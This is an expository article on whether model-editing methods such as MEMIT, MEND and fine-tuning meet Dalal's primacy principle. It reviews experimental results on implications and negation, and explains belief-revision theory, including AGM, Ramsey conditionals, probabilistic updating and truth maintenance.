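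Li and colleagues also varied the wording. In one setting, they edited and tested with the same questions. In another, they tested with rewordings, which corresponds to irrelevance of syntax. In a third, they used one question template for all facts with the same relation, to see whether an editor would confuse facts that look alike.

### What the edited models answered

The two models were BART (2020), with about 139 million parameters, and GPT-2 XL (2019), with 1.5 billion. Both were small and old by 2023, when Li and colleagues published their results. The table gives the GPT-2 XL results after the update phase, in per cent. The columns for facts come from the setting that used the same questions for editing and testing. The random baseline picks from the answers that occur in the two phases.

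| Method | New facts stated | Other specific facts unchanged | Unrelated facts unchanged | New implications given | Other implications unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99.3 | 77.4 | 40.4 | 9.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 85.2 | 58.1 | 94.2 | 0.7 | 94.2 |
| MEND | 49.5 | 98.3 | 64.2 | 11.7 | 62.0 |
| Random answers | 5.1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 8.6 |

Fine-tuning satisfies primacy almost perfectly, and MEMIT does so in most cases, if the principle only requires the model to produce the new fact. No editor does much better than random answers if the principle also covers the fact's implications. The results for BART are similar. Fine-tuning produced 89.9% of the new facts but only 6.5% of the new implications, and MEND produced 11.0% of the implications.

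Fine-tuning provides the clearest evidence that the models failed to combine facts they had. After the establish phase, GPT-2 XL stated 98.7% of the original specific facts. After the update, it stated 99.3% of the new ones and still gave its earlier answers to 77.4% of the others. So both premises were usually available, but the model rarely gave the conclusion. This failure was present before the update, when the model gave only 20.0% of the original implications.

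The MEMIT result is harder to interpret. MEMIT established only 34.1% of the original specific facts, so a premise was often missing. It gave only 0.5% of the original implications, so the 0.7% after the update is unsurprising. The 94.2% for unchanged implications also looks better than it is, because almost none of the original answers were correct and the edited model was mostly repeating wrong ones. Li and colleagues conclude that MEMIT treats an implication as unrelated to its premises, because it left implications unchanged exactly as often as unrelated facts. This conclusion fits MEMIT's objective, but the low starting score would produce the same pattern.

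Preliminary experiments had shown that MEND performed poorly over several rounds of editing, so Li and colleagues gave it an easier start by fine-tuning the models on the original facts before running its update phase. Its implication score of 11.7% is the best in the table, but only three percentage points above random answers. The edited models also produced only half of the new facts, which limits how many new implications they could have derived.

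The ranking of the editors on direct edits differs from earlier reports. Meng and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT-J and measured success rates of 96.7% for MEMIT, 69.6% for a version of fine-tuning designed to limit forgetting, and 19.4% for MEND. The models and the fine-tuning methods differed, so neither ranking refutes the other. Each DepEdit set also contains many facts with the same relations, which makes them easier to confuse.

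All three editors did worse when Li and colleagues tested them with rewordings. The share of new facts that GPT-2 XL stated fell from 85.2% to 56.4% with MEMIT and from 49.5% to 32.1% with MEND. With fine-tuning, it fell only from 99.3% to 95.7%, although on BART it fell from 89.9% to 61.2%. With a single template per relation, MEND's success rate on GPT-2 XL fell to 43.3%, while the rates for the other two editors hardly changed. Mitchell and colleagues had already shown a failure of this kind, in which MEND corrected a model's answer about the president of Mexico and the model then gave the same name for the vice president.

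Li and colleagues also tried to teach the rule directly, by fine-tuning the models to produce each implication from its two premises. On GPT-2 XL all three implication scores stayed the same to two decimal places, and on BART the share of new implications rose from 6.53% to 6.57%. They conclude that language models do not internalise if-then rules written in natural language, which is too broad a conclusion to draw from one training method on two small models. The identical scores on GPT-2 XL may mean that the extra training had almost no effect.

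The test was easy in other respects, because each knowledge set had a single rule and the researchers chose the edits so that facts and implications never contradicted each other. DepEdit also leaves out quantified and probabilistic statements, though the researchers think primacy applies to them too.

### Why did the implications fail?

Li and colleagues considered two possible obstacles. Perhaps no single change to the weights can easily incorporate both a new fact and its implication. Or perhaps such a change exists, but an editor given only the new fact cannot find it.

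To examine the first possibility, they compared gradients. For each question-answer pair, they computed the direction in which the weights should move to make the answer more probable. They then measured the cosine similarity of pairs of directions, g·h / (‖g‖‖h‖), which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The averages were:

| Pair of questions | Cosine similarity |
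|---|---|
| A fact and its rewording | 0.77 |
| A premise and its implication | 0.52 |
| Two facts with similar wording | 0.51 |
| Two random facts | 0.35 |

A similarity of 0.52 means that a small step towards learning the premise also makes the implication's answer more probable, by about half as much as the best step of the same length would. The two changes are therefore fairly compatible, and Li and colleagues inferred that the main obstacle is finding the right direction for the implication.

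The figures only partly support this inference. To compute the implication's gradient, the researchers had to supply its correct answer, whereas an editor given "Franklin is from London" would first have to work out "the UK". The similarity may also have little to do with logic, because "Which city was Franklin from?" and "Which country was Franklin from?" share most of their words, and pairs of facts with similar wording scored almost the same.

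A later, separate study by Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, strengthens this suspicion. It applied the same similarity measure to GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The more similar the gradients of two related facts were, the better an edit to one carried over to the other, with correlations as high as 0.85. But a fact and its negation also had very similar gradients. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". High similarity therefore seems to be a sign that an edit will spread to another question, but not that it will spread correctly. Qin and colleagues add that they found a correlation and did not establish a cause.

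Li and colleagues tested the second possibility by retraining MEND on BART. They added the term −log p̃(a_I | q_I) to its training loss, where q_I is a question about an implication and a_I its answer, so that MEND would treat implications much as it treats paraphrases. For this experiment they cut each knowledge set to six facts and three implications, and changed four of the facts and two of the implications. The training and test sets shared rules but had different entities. Retraining did not help. BART gave 10.8% of the new implications with ordinary MEND and 9.6% with the retrained version. Liu, Durrett and Choi later had partial success with the same basic idea.

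In a control experiment without the editor, Li and colleagues put the premises into BART's prompt, mixed with randomly chosen unrelated facts, and asked about the implication. BART now gave 84.4% of the new implications. A small model can therefore draw these conclusions when the premises are in its prompt, so the inference itself was probably not too hard.

But BART had been trained for this task, on the same rules that appeared in the test. The 84.4% shows that the model could learn to apply a familiar rule to new names, but it is weaker evidence that the model could follow a rule it had never seen. The result also can't be compared directly with the 9.7% that fine-tuning achieved on GPT-2 XL, because BART was tested on smaller knowledge sets. The fairer comparison is with the retrained MEND, which had also been trained on implications and reached only 9.6% on the same smaller sets.

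## Which logical operations does the principle cover?

Li and colleagues write that primacy applies to every logical operation, including quantification ("all" and "some") and probabilistic entailment. Their own test, DepEdit, covers only rules with two premises joined by "and", and edits that supply a simple fact such as "Franklin is from London".

The formula ψ∘μ ⊨ μ supports the broad claim because it puts no restriction on the form of μ. The new information can be a negation or a rule as well as a simple fact. But the formula is meaningful only in a language that can express μ and has a definition of entailment. Dalal worked in propositional logic, which builds sentences from atoms with "not", "and", "or" and "if", and left first-order logic (which adds "all" and "some") and languages for describing beliefs to future work.

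| New information | What primacy demands | Tests on edited models |
|---|---|---|
| Not p | The revised knowledge rules out p | Several, with poor results |
| p and q | Both are accepted | Only as batches of separate facts |
| p or q | At least one is true, no matter which | None known |
| If p then q (as a plain rule) | p is never true while q is false | One attempt to train rules in, without effect |
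| If p were true, q would be | A later revision by p leads to q | None known |
| All F are G | Every F is G, including any not yet recorded | Partial: edits to categories and to scientific rules |
| p has probability c | The revised probability of p is c | One comparison with a Bayesian model |
| p, and you do not believe p | Nothing can meet the demand | None known |

### Negation

If the new information is "Franklin is not from New York", primacy requires only that the revised knowledge rule out New York. Dalal's operator flips only n, changing {n, s} to {s}, so Franklin is still from the USA but the city is unknown.

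An edit changes the triple (s, r, o) to (s, r, o′). This format can specify a new object but cannot express "any object except o". *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* gives the example of a British prime minister who no longer lives at 10 Downing Street. There are several places the prime minister might live instead, and little reason to prefer one, so it is unclear what the edited model should answer.

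One can still check whether the model avoids the excluded answer. Liu and colleagues did this for nine locate-then-edit methods (MEMIT and eight others published in 2024 or 2025) on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 2,000 edits from each of four datasets, in batches of 100. In their running example, the model originally gives French as the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux, and the target of the edit is English. They wrote each edit in a positive form ("is English") and a negative form ("is not English"), and then asked the model to complete both "is" and "is not".

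The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama-3-8B answered with the target, as a range across the nine methods. Only exact matches counted.

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 95.6–98.4 | 66.9–76.7 | 96.0–97.8 | 75.6–86.4 |
| zsRE | 93.6–96.4 | 83.0–88.6 | 93.6–95.7 | 81.9–91.9 |
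| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7 | 52.4–64.9 | 77.2–95.9 | 67.3–81.8 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.1–78.3 | 4.2–8.2 | 59.4–73.8 | 34.2–55.8 |

"English" is a good answer in the first and third columns of figures and a wrong one in the other two. The last column is the most damaging for primacy. There, the editor has told the model that Darrieux's mother language is not English, yet the model answers "English" when asked what it is. No consistent body of knowledge can entail both the new statement and that answer. Unlike the failures in DepEdit, this one can be seen without a rule or a second fact.

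The edit also violates minimal change. If the model encoded French as her mother language, that already implied that her mother language was not English, so the new information should have changed nothing. Instead, the edit shifted the model's answer to English, which it was supposed to exclude.

Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly, although its edits succeeded less reliably. After negative edits with MEMIT on MQuAKE, it gave the target almost equally often whether the prompt used "is not" (43.0% of cases) or "is" (43.9%).

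On Wiki-Counterfact, a positive edit followed by an "is not" question produced the new object in at most 8.2% of cases on Llama and 14.8% on Qwen, so Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they say that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. But the models may not have understood the negation. Under the more usual criterion, which compares only the probabilities of the new and old objects, Llama still assigned the new object a higher probability in 76% to 81% of these cases, even though the old one would have been correct after "is not".

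A likely reason is how these methods store an edit. They compute the key at the last token of the subject, here "Darrieux". Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so the key is computed before the word "not" is processed. For sentences of this form, the positive and negative edits therefore have the same key, and in both cases the editor searches for a value that makes the model output "English". Liu and colleagues similarly suspect that the objective ties the subject to the target and gives the words between them little influence. They compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

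Their experiment has no baseline for negated questions, and unedited models are bad at these too. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models give the same answer when a question is negated in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by giving "Madrid" as a city that is not the capital of Spain. The models handle negation by suppressing the original answer, and fail when the suppression is too weak. If an edit makes "English" extremely probable, that answer may be hard to suppress. So the results for "is not" questions probably reflect a weakness the models had before editing as well as a fault in the editing. This doesn't explain the results in the last column, where the question contains no negation.

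Fine-tuning can lose a negation too. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and the models then treated the claim as true. The locate-then-edit procedure is therefore probably not the whole explanation. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) tried to improve models that were poor at detecting false claims in negated text by writing negated facts into them with AlphaEdit, one of the nine methods. With 1,000 edits, the models did slightly better on negated examples, but in one test they did worse on the original, unnegated examples.

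### Asking whether the new statement is true

Liu and colleagues also ran a fact-checking test. After a positive edit, they gave the model the whole statement, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and told it to reply "True" or "False". This is closer than the usual completion test to Dalal's setting, where a revised knowledge base must answer yes when asked whether the new sentence is true.

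The results for MEMIT, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Llama completes with the target | Llama answers "True" | Qwen completes with the target | Qwen answers "True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 98.2 | 64.6 | 93.4 | 37.3 |
| zsRE | 95.4 | 64.4 | 96.5 | 48.8 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 32.8 | 69.9 | 14.9 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 60.9 | 58.0 | 13.6 |

Across the nine methods, the share of "True" answers ranged from 11.9% to 76.5%, so a model can complete a sentence with the new fact and then label the same sentence false.

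The scores are probably somewhat too low. Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, but kept those it called true before and false after. They also used only statements that should have become true, so a model that tends to answer "False" would score badly for that reason alone. Testing statements that should have become false, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French", would have shown how much of the gap this tendency explains. It seems unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap exceeds 50 percentage points in several cases.

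### Conjunction

Revising by "p and q" must make both p and q follow. Revising by p and then by q doesn't always do this, because primacy protects only the latest statement.

In the Franklin example, revising by two pieces of new information in sequence gives a different result from revising by their conjunction. Suppose the first piece is the rule "if Franklin is from London, he is from the UK". The old knowledge already entails this rule, because it includes that he is not from London, so nothing changes. The second piece is "Franklin is from London". Dalal's operator now gives {n, l, s}, where he is from London but not from the UK, so the rule no longer holds. If both pieces arrive as one conjunction, the result must satisfy both. The operator then gives {n, l, s, k}, where he is from the UK (and also from the USA, since no rule forbids it).

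AGM theory has two postulates that, as Camargo explains, relate revising by a conjunction to revising in two steps. If q is compatible with the result of revising by p, then revising by "p and q" gives the same beliefs as revising by p and then simply adding q. In the example, London is not compatible with the result of the first step, so the two procedures can give different beliefs.

Editing researchers test conjunctions only indirectly, when they make many edits at once. They then report the share of new facts that the model outputs, which is a more lenient standard than primacy. MEMIT's score of 98.2% on Multi-Counterfact means that about 36 of the 2,000 new facts are missing, so the revision would have failed if those facts had been a single conjunction.

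### Disjunction

When the new information is a disjunction, the revised knowledge must entail that at least one of the disjuncts is true, but it need not settle which. In Dalal's example, the old knowledge is "a and b", and the new information is "not a, or not b". The old knowledge has one model, {a, b}, in which both a and b are true. Flipping one truth value gives the models {a} and {b}. The new information is true in both, so the revised knowledge is that exactly one of a and b is true.

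The new statement would also allow both a and b to be false. Four earlier methods, by Fagin and colleagues, Winslett, Ginsberg and Weber, keep only "not a, or not b". This result satisfies primacy just as well. Dalal objects that it discards all the old knowledge, when the conflict requires giving up only one of the two beliefs. Two of the four methods would give Dalal's answer if the database listed a and b as separate sentences instead of joining them with "and".

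Under AGM theory, a person who learns "p or q" may also come to believe p outright, if p was much more plausible than q. If a revision method satisfies all eight AGM postulates, then revising by "p or q" gives the same beliefs as revising by p, the same beliefs as revising by q, or only the beliefs those two revisions share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result to Hans Rott.

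A fact that looks simple can be a disjunction. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* gives the example of learning from a reliable source that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. One could write this as an ordinary triple of subject, relation and object, but it amounts to a long disjunction, in which both are American, or both are Canadian, or both are from some third country. The paper finds no clear answer to what probability an edited model should then give to "American" as Obama's nationality. The philosopher David Lewis proposed judging such cases by which possible world is most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is.

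Counting flips narrows the options a little. Suppose a protected rule gives everyone exactly one nationality. Making both men American takes two flips, since Trudeau loses one nationality and gains another. Making both Canadian also takes two, and making both nationals of a third country takes four. Dalal's operator therefore allows only the first two possibilities. It doesn't favor either one, but a language model completing "Obama's nationality is" has to give one answer.

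The same reason makes it hard to build a test set with one correct answer per question. Testing primacy alone would be easier, because one could ask the edited model for both men's nationalities and check only that the answers match.

### Rules as new information

In propositional logic, "if p then q" means the same as "not p, or q". Accepting a new rule therefore means accepting a disjunction, and as with other disjunctions, this doesn't determine which old belief to give up.

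Li and colleagues' example of Tim Cook can illustrate this. Suppose that the old knowledge lists Cook as the chief executive of Apple but as an employee of IBM, and so implies that Apple does not employ him. The new information is the rule that if Cook is Apple's chief executive, Apple employs him. Somebody who trusts the list of chief executives will conclude that Apple employs Cook, while somebody who trusts the employment records will conclude that he is not the chief executive.

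Each repair takes one flip, so Dalal's operator leaves both possible. After the revision, we know only that c and e are both true or both false. This satisfies primacy but loses a good belief about who runs Apple. To avoid this, we have to specify which of the old facts is better entrenched, and the new rule doesn't contain that information.

DepEdit avoids the problem because its rules are in place from the start and only the facts change. Li and colleagues came closest to testing a rule as new information when they tried to train the rules into the models, as described above, but the training had almost no effect.

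### Conditionals and the Ramsey test

A plain rule is a poor translation of many sentences with "if". The old knowledge entails that Franklin is not from London, so it also entails every plain rule that begins "if Franklin is from London", even one that ends "he is from Japan". Someone who asks what would follow if Franklin were from London wants a conditional that holds for only some endings.

The Ramsey test, which goes back to a suggestion by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, provides one by way of belief revision. To decide whether to accept "if p were true, q would be", written p ⇒ q, one revises by p in imagination and checks whether q follows:

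(p ⇒ q) ∈ K if and only if q ∈ K ∗ p

Dalal defines counterfactuals in the same way. Which counterfactuals the test accepts depends on the method of revision. If the four rules are protected, it accepts "if Franklin were from London, he would be from the UK". If they are not, Dalal's operator produces {n, l, s}, and the test accepts "if Franklin were from London, he would still be from the USA".

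If such a conditional arrives as new information, primacy therefore requires a change in how the person would respond to p later on, not a new belief about the world.

In 1986 Gärdenfors proved that belief sets cannot contain these conditionals and also obey the AGM postulates, except in trivial cases. A version of the argument with three cities shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose it is logically impossible to be from two cities, and a person has no idea whether Franklin is from New York, London, Paris or somewhere else.

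1. If the person learns "New York or London", a further revision by "London or Paris" would leave only London. By the Ramsey test, the person now accepts "if he were from London or Paris, he would be from London".
2. If the person learns "New York or Paris" instead, the same reasoning gives "if he were from London or Paris, he would be from Paris".
3. If the person learns "New York", this entails both of the weaker statements. Adding a compatible belief removes nothing, so the person's beliefs include everything from the first two cases, and with it both conditionals.
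4. The person then learns that Franklin is in fact from London or Paris. By the two conditionals, the revised beliefs must place him in London and also in Paris, which is a contradiction.

AGM theory rules out this outcome because the new information in the last step was consistent. The argument requires only three mutually exclusive possibilities that are all open at the start, so the postulates and the test are compatible only in systems of belief too simple to include three such possibilities.

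The problem is in the third step, which treats a conditional as one more belief for an expansion to preserve. Learning that Franklin is from New York should have changed what the person would conclude on hearing "London or Paris". Contraction, the operation of giving up a belief, is only supposed to remove beliefs, but it can also create conditionals. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a hotel guest stops believing that the man next door is deaf, and so comes to accept "if I practise the trumpet at night, I will keep him awake".

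Rott rejected the test. Levi accepted it as a standard for judging conditionals but kept them out of the belief set. On Levi's view, primacy does not cover conditionals because one cannot revise by them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no AGM-style operation is generally accepted as dealing adequately with conditionals. Anyone who wants to extend the principle to all logical operations would first have to settle how to treat them.

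### "All" and "some"

A new "all" statement must hold for every instance. If the new information is that all European swans are black, the revised knowledge must imply that the swan in the trap is black, along with every other European swan, including those nobody has recorded yet. A conjunction of separate facts about individual swans can replace the general statement only if there is a fixed, finite list of swans.

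A "some" statement behaves like a disjunction. If the new information is that one of Franklin's brothers was from London, the revised knowledge must include that without specifying which one.

These demands suit a knowledge base that stores general sentences, but they fit badly with editors that change one triple at a time. *TAXI* (2024) tests a related kind of edit, changing a subject's category and then checking whether its properties change too. For example, reclassifying a cobra as a dog should also change the model's answer about whether a cobra has legs. The editor receives only the subject and the new category, so the model has to supply the properties. But the new information is that one thing belongs to a category. The general statement that dogs have legs is old knowledge that the model should keep and apply, much like a rule in DepEdit.

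*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a new "all" statement. It edits 200 rules from mathematics and physics, and tests whether each change shows up in the rule's formula, its description in words and concrete instances of it. Tracing suggested that models hold formulas and descriptions mostly in earlier layers, while instances were more associated with the middle layers. The paper's method therefore makes one change to the early layers for the formula and description, and another to the middle layers for the instances. This worked substantially better on rules than existing methods.

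The improvement is useful but limited evidence that a model can take in a general statement. If the instances need their own update, the model may be learning them alongside the rule rather than deriving them from it. Any such test can also check only a sample of the instances, while primacy covers all of them.

### Probability

Dalal's principle treats belief as all or nothing. In a probabilistic account, a person gives each statement a number between 0 and 1, and new information changes the numbers. The standard method is Bayes' rule, also called conditioning. After learning s, the new probability of any statement x is

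p′(x) = p(s and x) / p(s)

Setting x = s gives p′(s) = 1. Conditioning therefore satisfies primacy in the strongest possible form, because the new statement becomes certain however unlikely it was before.

The rule is undefined if the old probability of s was 0, so a person can't use it to accept something they had ruled out completely. And once s has probability 1, "not s" has probability 0, and no later use of the rule can raise it. AGM revision has neither problem. A person can revise by "Franklin is from London" and afterwards by "Franklin is not from London", and primacy holds each time.

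Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, handles information that is less than certain. Someone first decides on a new probability c for s, and the rule then works out the rest:

p′(x) = c · p(x | s) + (1 − c) · p(x | not s)

Here p(x | s) is the old probability of x given s. Suppose a person believes that if Franklin is from London, the probability that he is from the UK is 0.99, and if he is not, it is 0.05. A fairly reliable source then raises the probability that he is from London to 0.8. The probability that he is from the UK becomes 0.8 · 0.99 + 0.2 · 0.05 = 0.802. With c = 1, Jeffrey's rule becomes conditioning, and the result is 0.99.

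Whether Jeffrey's rule violates primacy depends on how the new information is described. If the new information is "Franklin is from London", the rule violates primacy whenever c is below 1, because the person still isn't certain of it. If the new information is "Franklin is from London with probability 0.8", the rule satisfies the principle exactly. The principle doesn't specify which description is right, so somebody must choose one before applying it.

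Camargo compares several ways of revising a ranking of worlds, and one of them shows the same effect without exact probabilities. It treats the input as mild evidence and makes every world in which the new statement is false one degree less plausible. If the best of these worlds were one degree more plausible than the best worlds in which the statement is true, the two become equally plausible. The person then stops disbelieving the statement but does not yet believe it, which violates the success postulate. Camargo still regards this as a useful model of learning from weak evidence.

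If primacy were relaxed to require only that a new statement become probable enough, say above 0.95, two statements could each meet the requirement while their conjunction did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two statements that are both true with probability 0.94, while each is true without the other with probability 0.02. Each statement then has probability 0.96 and passes the threshold, but their conjunction, at 0.94, does not.

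Sven Ove Hansson's 2023 model avoids both this problem and the permanence of conditioning. It allows infinitely small probabilities, and counts a statement as fully believed if its probability is 1 or infinitely close to 1. The full beliefs then form a proper belief set. Probabilities change by Jeffrey's rule, and for consistent new information the resulting revisions of full beliefs are exactly the AGM ones. A full belief can later be given up because the alternatives keep an infinitely small probability.

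It can be hard for annotators to label the correct response when an entailment is only probable. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* gives the example of learning that an animal is a vertebrate and not an invertebrate. This should change one's estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but it is difficult to say by how much.

Existing editing methods hardly address degrees of belief. Fine-tuning BART to a loss below 10⁻⁷, as Li and colleagues did, makes the new answer more than 99.9999% probable, which is close to conditioning. At the other extreme, the criterion that only compares the new object with the old one would count an edit as successful if the new object had a probability of 3% and the old one 2%. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* adds that a language model can express uncertainty in words or in its next-token probabilities, and that it is not clear which an editor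 should change.

### Statements that revision makes false

Some true and consistent statements cannot be believed after a revision, whatever method one uses. One example is "Franklin is from London, and you do not believe that he is". This may well be true when somebody says it, but a person who accepts it must then believe that Franklin is from London, which makes the second half false.

Camargo works in a logic that can express beliefs about beliefs, with □p for "the agent believes p". Sentences of the form "p and not □p" are called Moorean, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. In this logic, agents always know what they believe. Suppose an agent believed the whole sentence:

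1. The agent would believe p, so □p would be true.
2. Knowing its own beliefs, the agent would believe □p.
3. The agent would also believe the second half of the sentence, "not □p".
4. Its beliefs would then contradict each other, which the logic excludes for any agent that still considers some world possible.

Therefore, no revision can satisfy the success postulate for every sentence of this language. Camargo restricts the postulate to sentences that aren't about the agent's own beliefs. The revised beliefs may still include beliefs about the agent's own beliefs, but the new information can't be about them.

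The problem does not arise in AGM theory or in Dalal's propositional language, because neither has a way to say that someone believes something. The proposed extension to languages for describing beliefs would have needed an exception clause like Camargo's.

An edit request can have the same form. "Franklin was from London, but this model answers New York" accurately describes a model before the edit. If the edit succeeds, the model answers London, and the second half of the sentence becomes false.

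## Why are derived facts harder to update than stated ones?

A stated fact has an entry of its own, which a program can overwrite. A derived fact such as "Franklin is from the USA" has none, so a program has to trace the effect of any change through the two facts and the rule that entail it. There are three cases to separate:

1. A premise changes. Franklin turns out to be from London, so "from the USA" must give way to "from the UK".
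2. The new information contradicts the derived fact. Franklin turns out not to be from the USA, so at least one of the two facts or the rule must be wrong.
3. Somebody withdraws a premise, but the derived fact has other support. The record that placed Franklin in New York proves unreliable, but he was also president of the USA, and only people from the USA can hold that office. He is still from the USA.

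Primacy guarantees that the revised knowledge includes "from London" or "not from the USA", but it doesn't determine what else must change. Primacy doesn't apply to the withdrawn record, because withdrawing a premise is a contraction rather than a revision.

### The same beliefs, held in different ways

In AGM theory, a belief set contains all its consequences. It doesn't include a record of where each belief came from, which Almeida and Casals list among the theory's weaknesses. "Franklin is from the USA" therefore has the same standing as "London is in the UK".

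This matters when we learn that Franklin is from London. Suppose that nobody can be from two cities or two countries. The new information rules out "from New York", but "from the USA" is still in the set as a belief in its own right. It conflicts with the conclusion that Franklin, as a Londoner, is from the UK. Dropping either "from the USA" or "London is in the UK" would remove the conflict, and there is no logical reason to prefer one over the other.

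A belief base lists only the stated beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls anything else that follows from them "merely derived". A person who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but has no interest in keeping that sentence after giving up the belief about Shakespeare. Changes to a belief base directly affect only the list, and a merely derived belief disappears when the stated beliefs no longer support it.

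In the Franklin example, suppose the base doesn't list "from the USA". The one-city rule requires removing "from New York", and "from the USA" then disappears automatically because nothing left in the base supports it. London's location and the rule about countries remain, and with the new fact they entail that Franklin is from the UK.

Now suppose that somebody had also entered "Franklin is from the USA" in the base. The sentence added no information, because it already followed from the others. But it no longer disappears with "from New York", and something else must go. There are three minimal ways to restore consistency:

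| Dropped along with "from New York" | What the revised base entails |
|---|---|
| "Franklin is from the USA" | He is from London and the UK |
| "London is in the UK" | He is from London and the USA, and London is not in the UK |
| The rule about countries | He is from London and the USA, although London is in the UK |

*Syntax-Based Approaches to Belief Revision* (Nebel, 1992) describes a method that treats all the listed sentences as equally important and keeps only what every possible repair has in common. Here, the method concludes that Franklin is in London and is from either the UK or the USA. To conclude that he is from the UK, we have to rank geography and the rule about countries above facts about Franklin, or protect both from revision entirely, as in the earlier calculation with four atoms.

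The redundant sentence changed the outcome, although the two bases mean the same thing. This violates Dalal's second principle, irrelevance of syntax, and Marianne Winslett complained of a "morbid sensitivity to the syntax" in such methods. Nebel replies that a base matters because it records which sentences somebody considers more valuable or better justified than others, not because of its wording, and that a revision should preserve as many of those sentences as it can.

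An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this reply. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob derives the second from the first and his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe should still expect Smith to vote for it, but Bob should now expect her not to. Their belief sets were identical, so a belief set alone can't explain the difference. AGM theory supplies the missing information by giving Abe and Bob different priority orderings over their beliefs.

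Without such an ordering, belief sets are useless for this purpose. Nebel notes that applying the equal-treatment method to a belief set gives full meet revision, which discards all the old knowledge. This happens because a belief set containing "Franklin is not from London" also contains "Franklin is not from London, or New York is not in the USA". Given the new fact that Franklin is from London, this second sentence contradicts the belief that New York is in the USA. The method treats the two equally, so it keeps neither. The same argument applies to every other old belief.

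AGM contraction can also restore premises that were given up. It satisfies the recovery postulate, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, so removing a belief and then adding it again restores all the original beliefs. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, finds out that the book is a novel, and gives up the derived belief that she had a child. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. By recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, on no better evidence than the novel. Contraction of a belief base doesn't have to satisfy this postulate.

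### When the new information contradicts a derived fact

A belief base does not determine which premise to give up. If the new statement is "Franklin is not from the USA", dropping his city, New York's location or the rule about countries would each satisfy primacy.

In Nebel's example, a police suspect claims to have gone swimming at the beach. The investigator saw that the sun was shining, and firmly believes that anyone who swims at the beach in the sun gets a tan. These three beliefs entail that the suspect is tanned, but the suspect is pale. If all three beliefs count equally, the investigator can conclude only that exactly one is false. Nebel instead ranks the tanning rule first, the observed sunshine second and the suspect's story last. The revision then keeps the first two and entails that the suspect was lying about the beach.

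A similar ranking for Franklin keeps the rule and the geography and drops "from New York". He is then from somewhere outside the USA.

Logic alone doesn't determine such a ranking, and dividing statements into protected rules and ordinary facts is often too coarse, because some rules should be protected more than others. Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith pointed out that "an object can only be in one place" has no exceptions, while "a room gets stuffy when something blocks the ventilation" fails if a window is open.

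Jon Doyle, who built the first truth maintenance system, argues in *Rational Belief Revision* (1991) that most knowledge in AI programs is too incomplete and ambiguous to supply a complete ranking of beliefs. Instead, people have partial guidelines, such as preferring the more specific belief, the more recent one, or the one from the better authority, and these can conflict. Doyle also proved that no method of combining such partial preferences meets every reasonable condition of rationality, a result closely related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. So there is probably no general procedure for deciding which premise to give up when a conclusion is contradicted.

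### Recording the reasons

A truth maintenance system takes a more direct approach to derived facts, which is to write down why the program believes them. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, gives a simplified description of the 1979 program. It stores beliefs as nodes, which are either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed), and it stores each reason as a triple

(I, O, c)

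The program must believe c if all the nodes in I are in and all the nodes in O are out. A premise has a reason with both lists empty. For Franklin, the program might store three reasons:

- ({}, {}, Franklin is from New York)
- ({}, {}, New York is in the USA)
- ({Franklin is from New York, New York is in the USA}, {}, Franklin is from the USA)

If somebody deletes the first reason, "from New York" goes out. The third reason then no longer applies, so "from the USA" goes out too. But if the program has also stored ({Franklin was president of the USA}, {}, Franklin is from the USA), and "Franklin was president of the USA" is in, then "from the USA" stays in. This is correct for a withdrawn premise, and the program doesn't need a ranking to do it.

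Every belief must also have a non-circular argument that starts from the premises. Suppose the program has recorded that Franklin has a US passport because he is from the USA, and that he is from the USA because he has a US passport. This requirement makes the program drop both beliefs once nothing else supports them, instead of keeping them because each supports the other.

The list O lets the program reason from the absence of information. For example, it might believe that Franklin still lives in New York as long as nobody has reported a move. Such beliefs are assumptions, the only beliefs the program will give up to resolve a contradiction. The program doesn't represent what its nodes mean, so somebody has to tell it that "from the USA" and "not from the USA" conflict. It then traces the reasons behind the conflict and gives up one of the assumptions. If it finds only premises and ordinary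 reasons, as in the Franklin example, it leaves the contradiction in place and believes both the new statement and the old conclusion.

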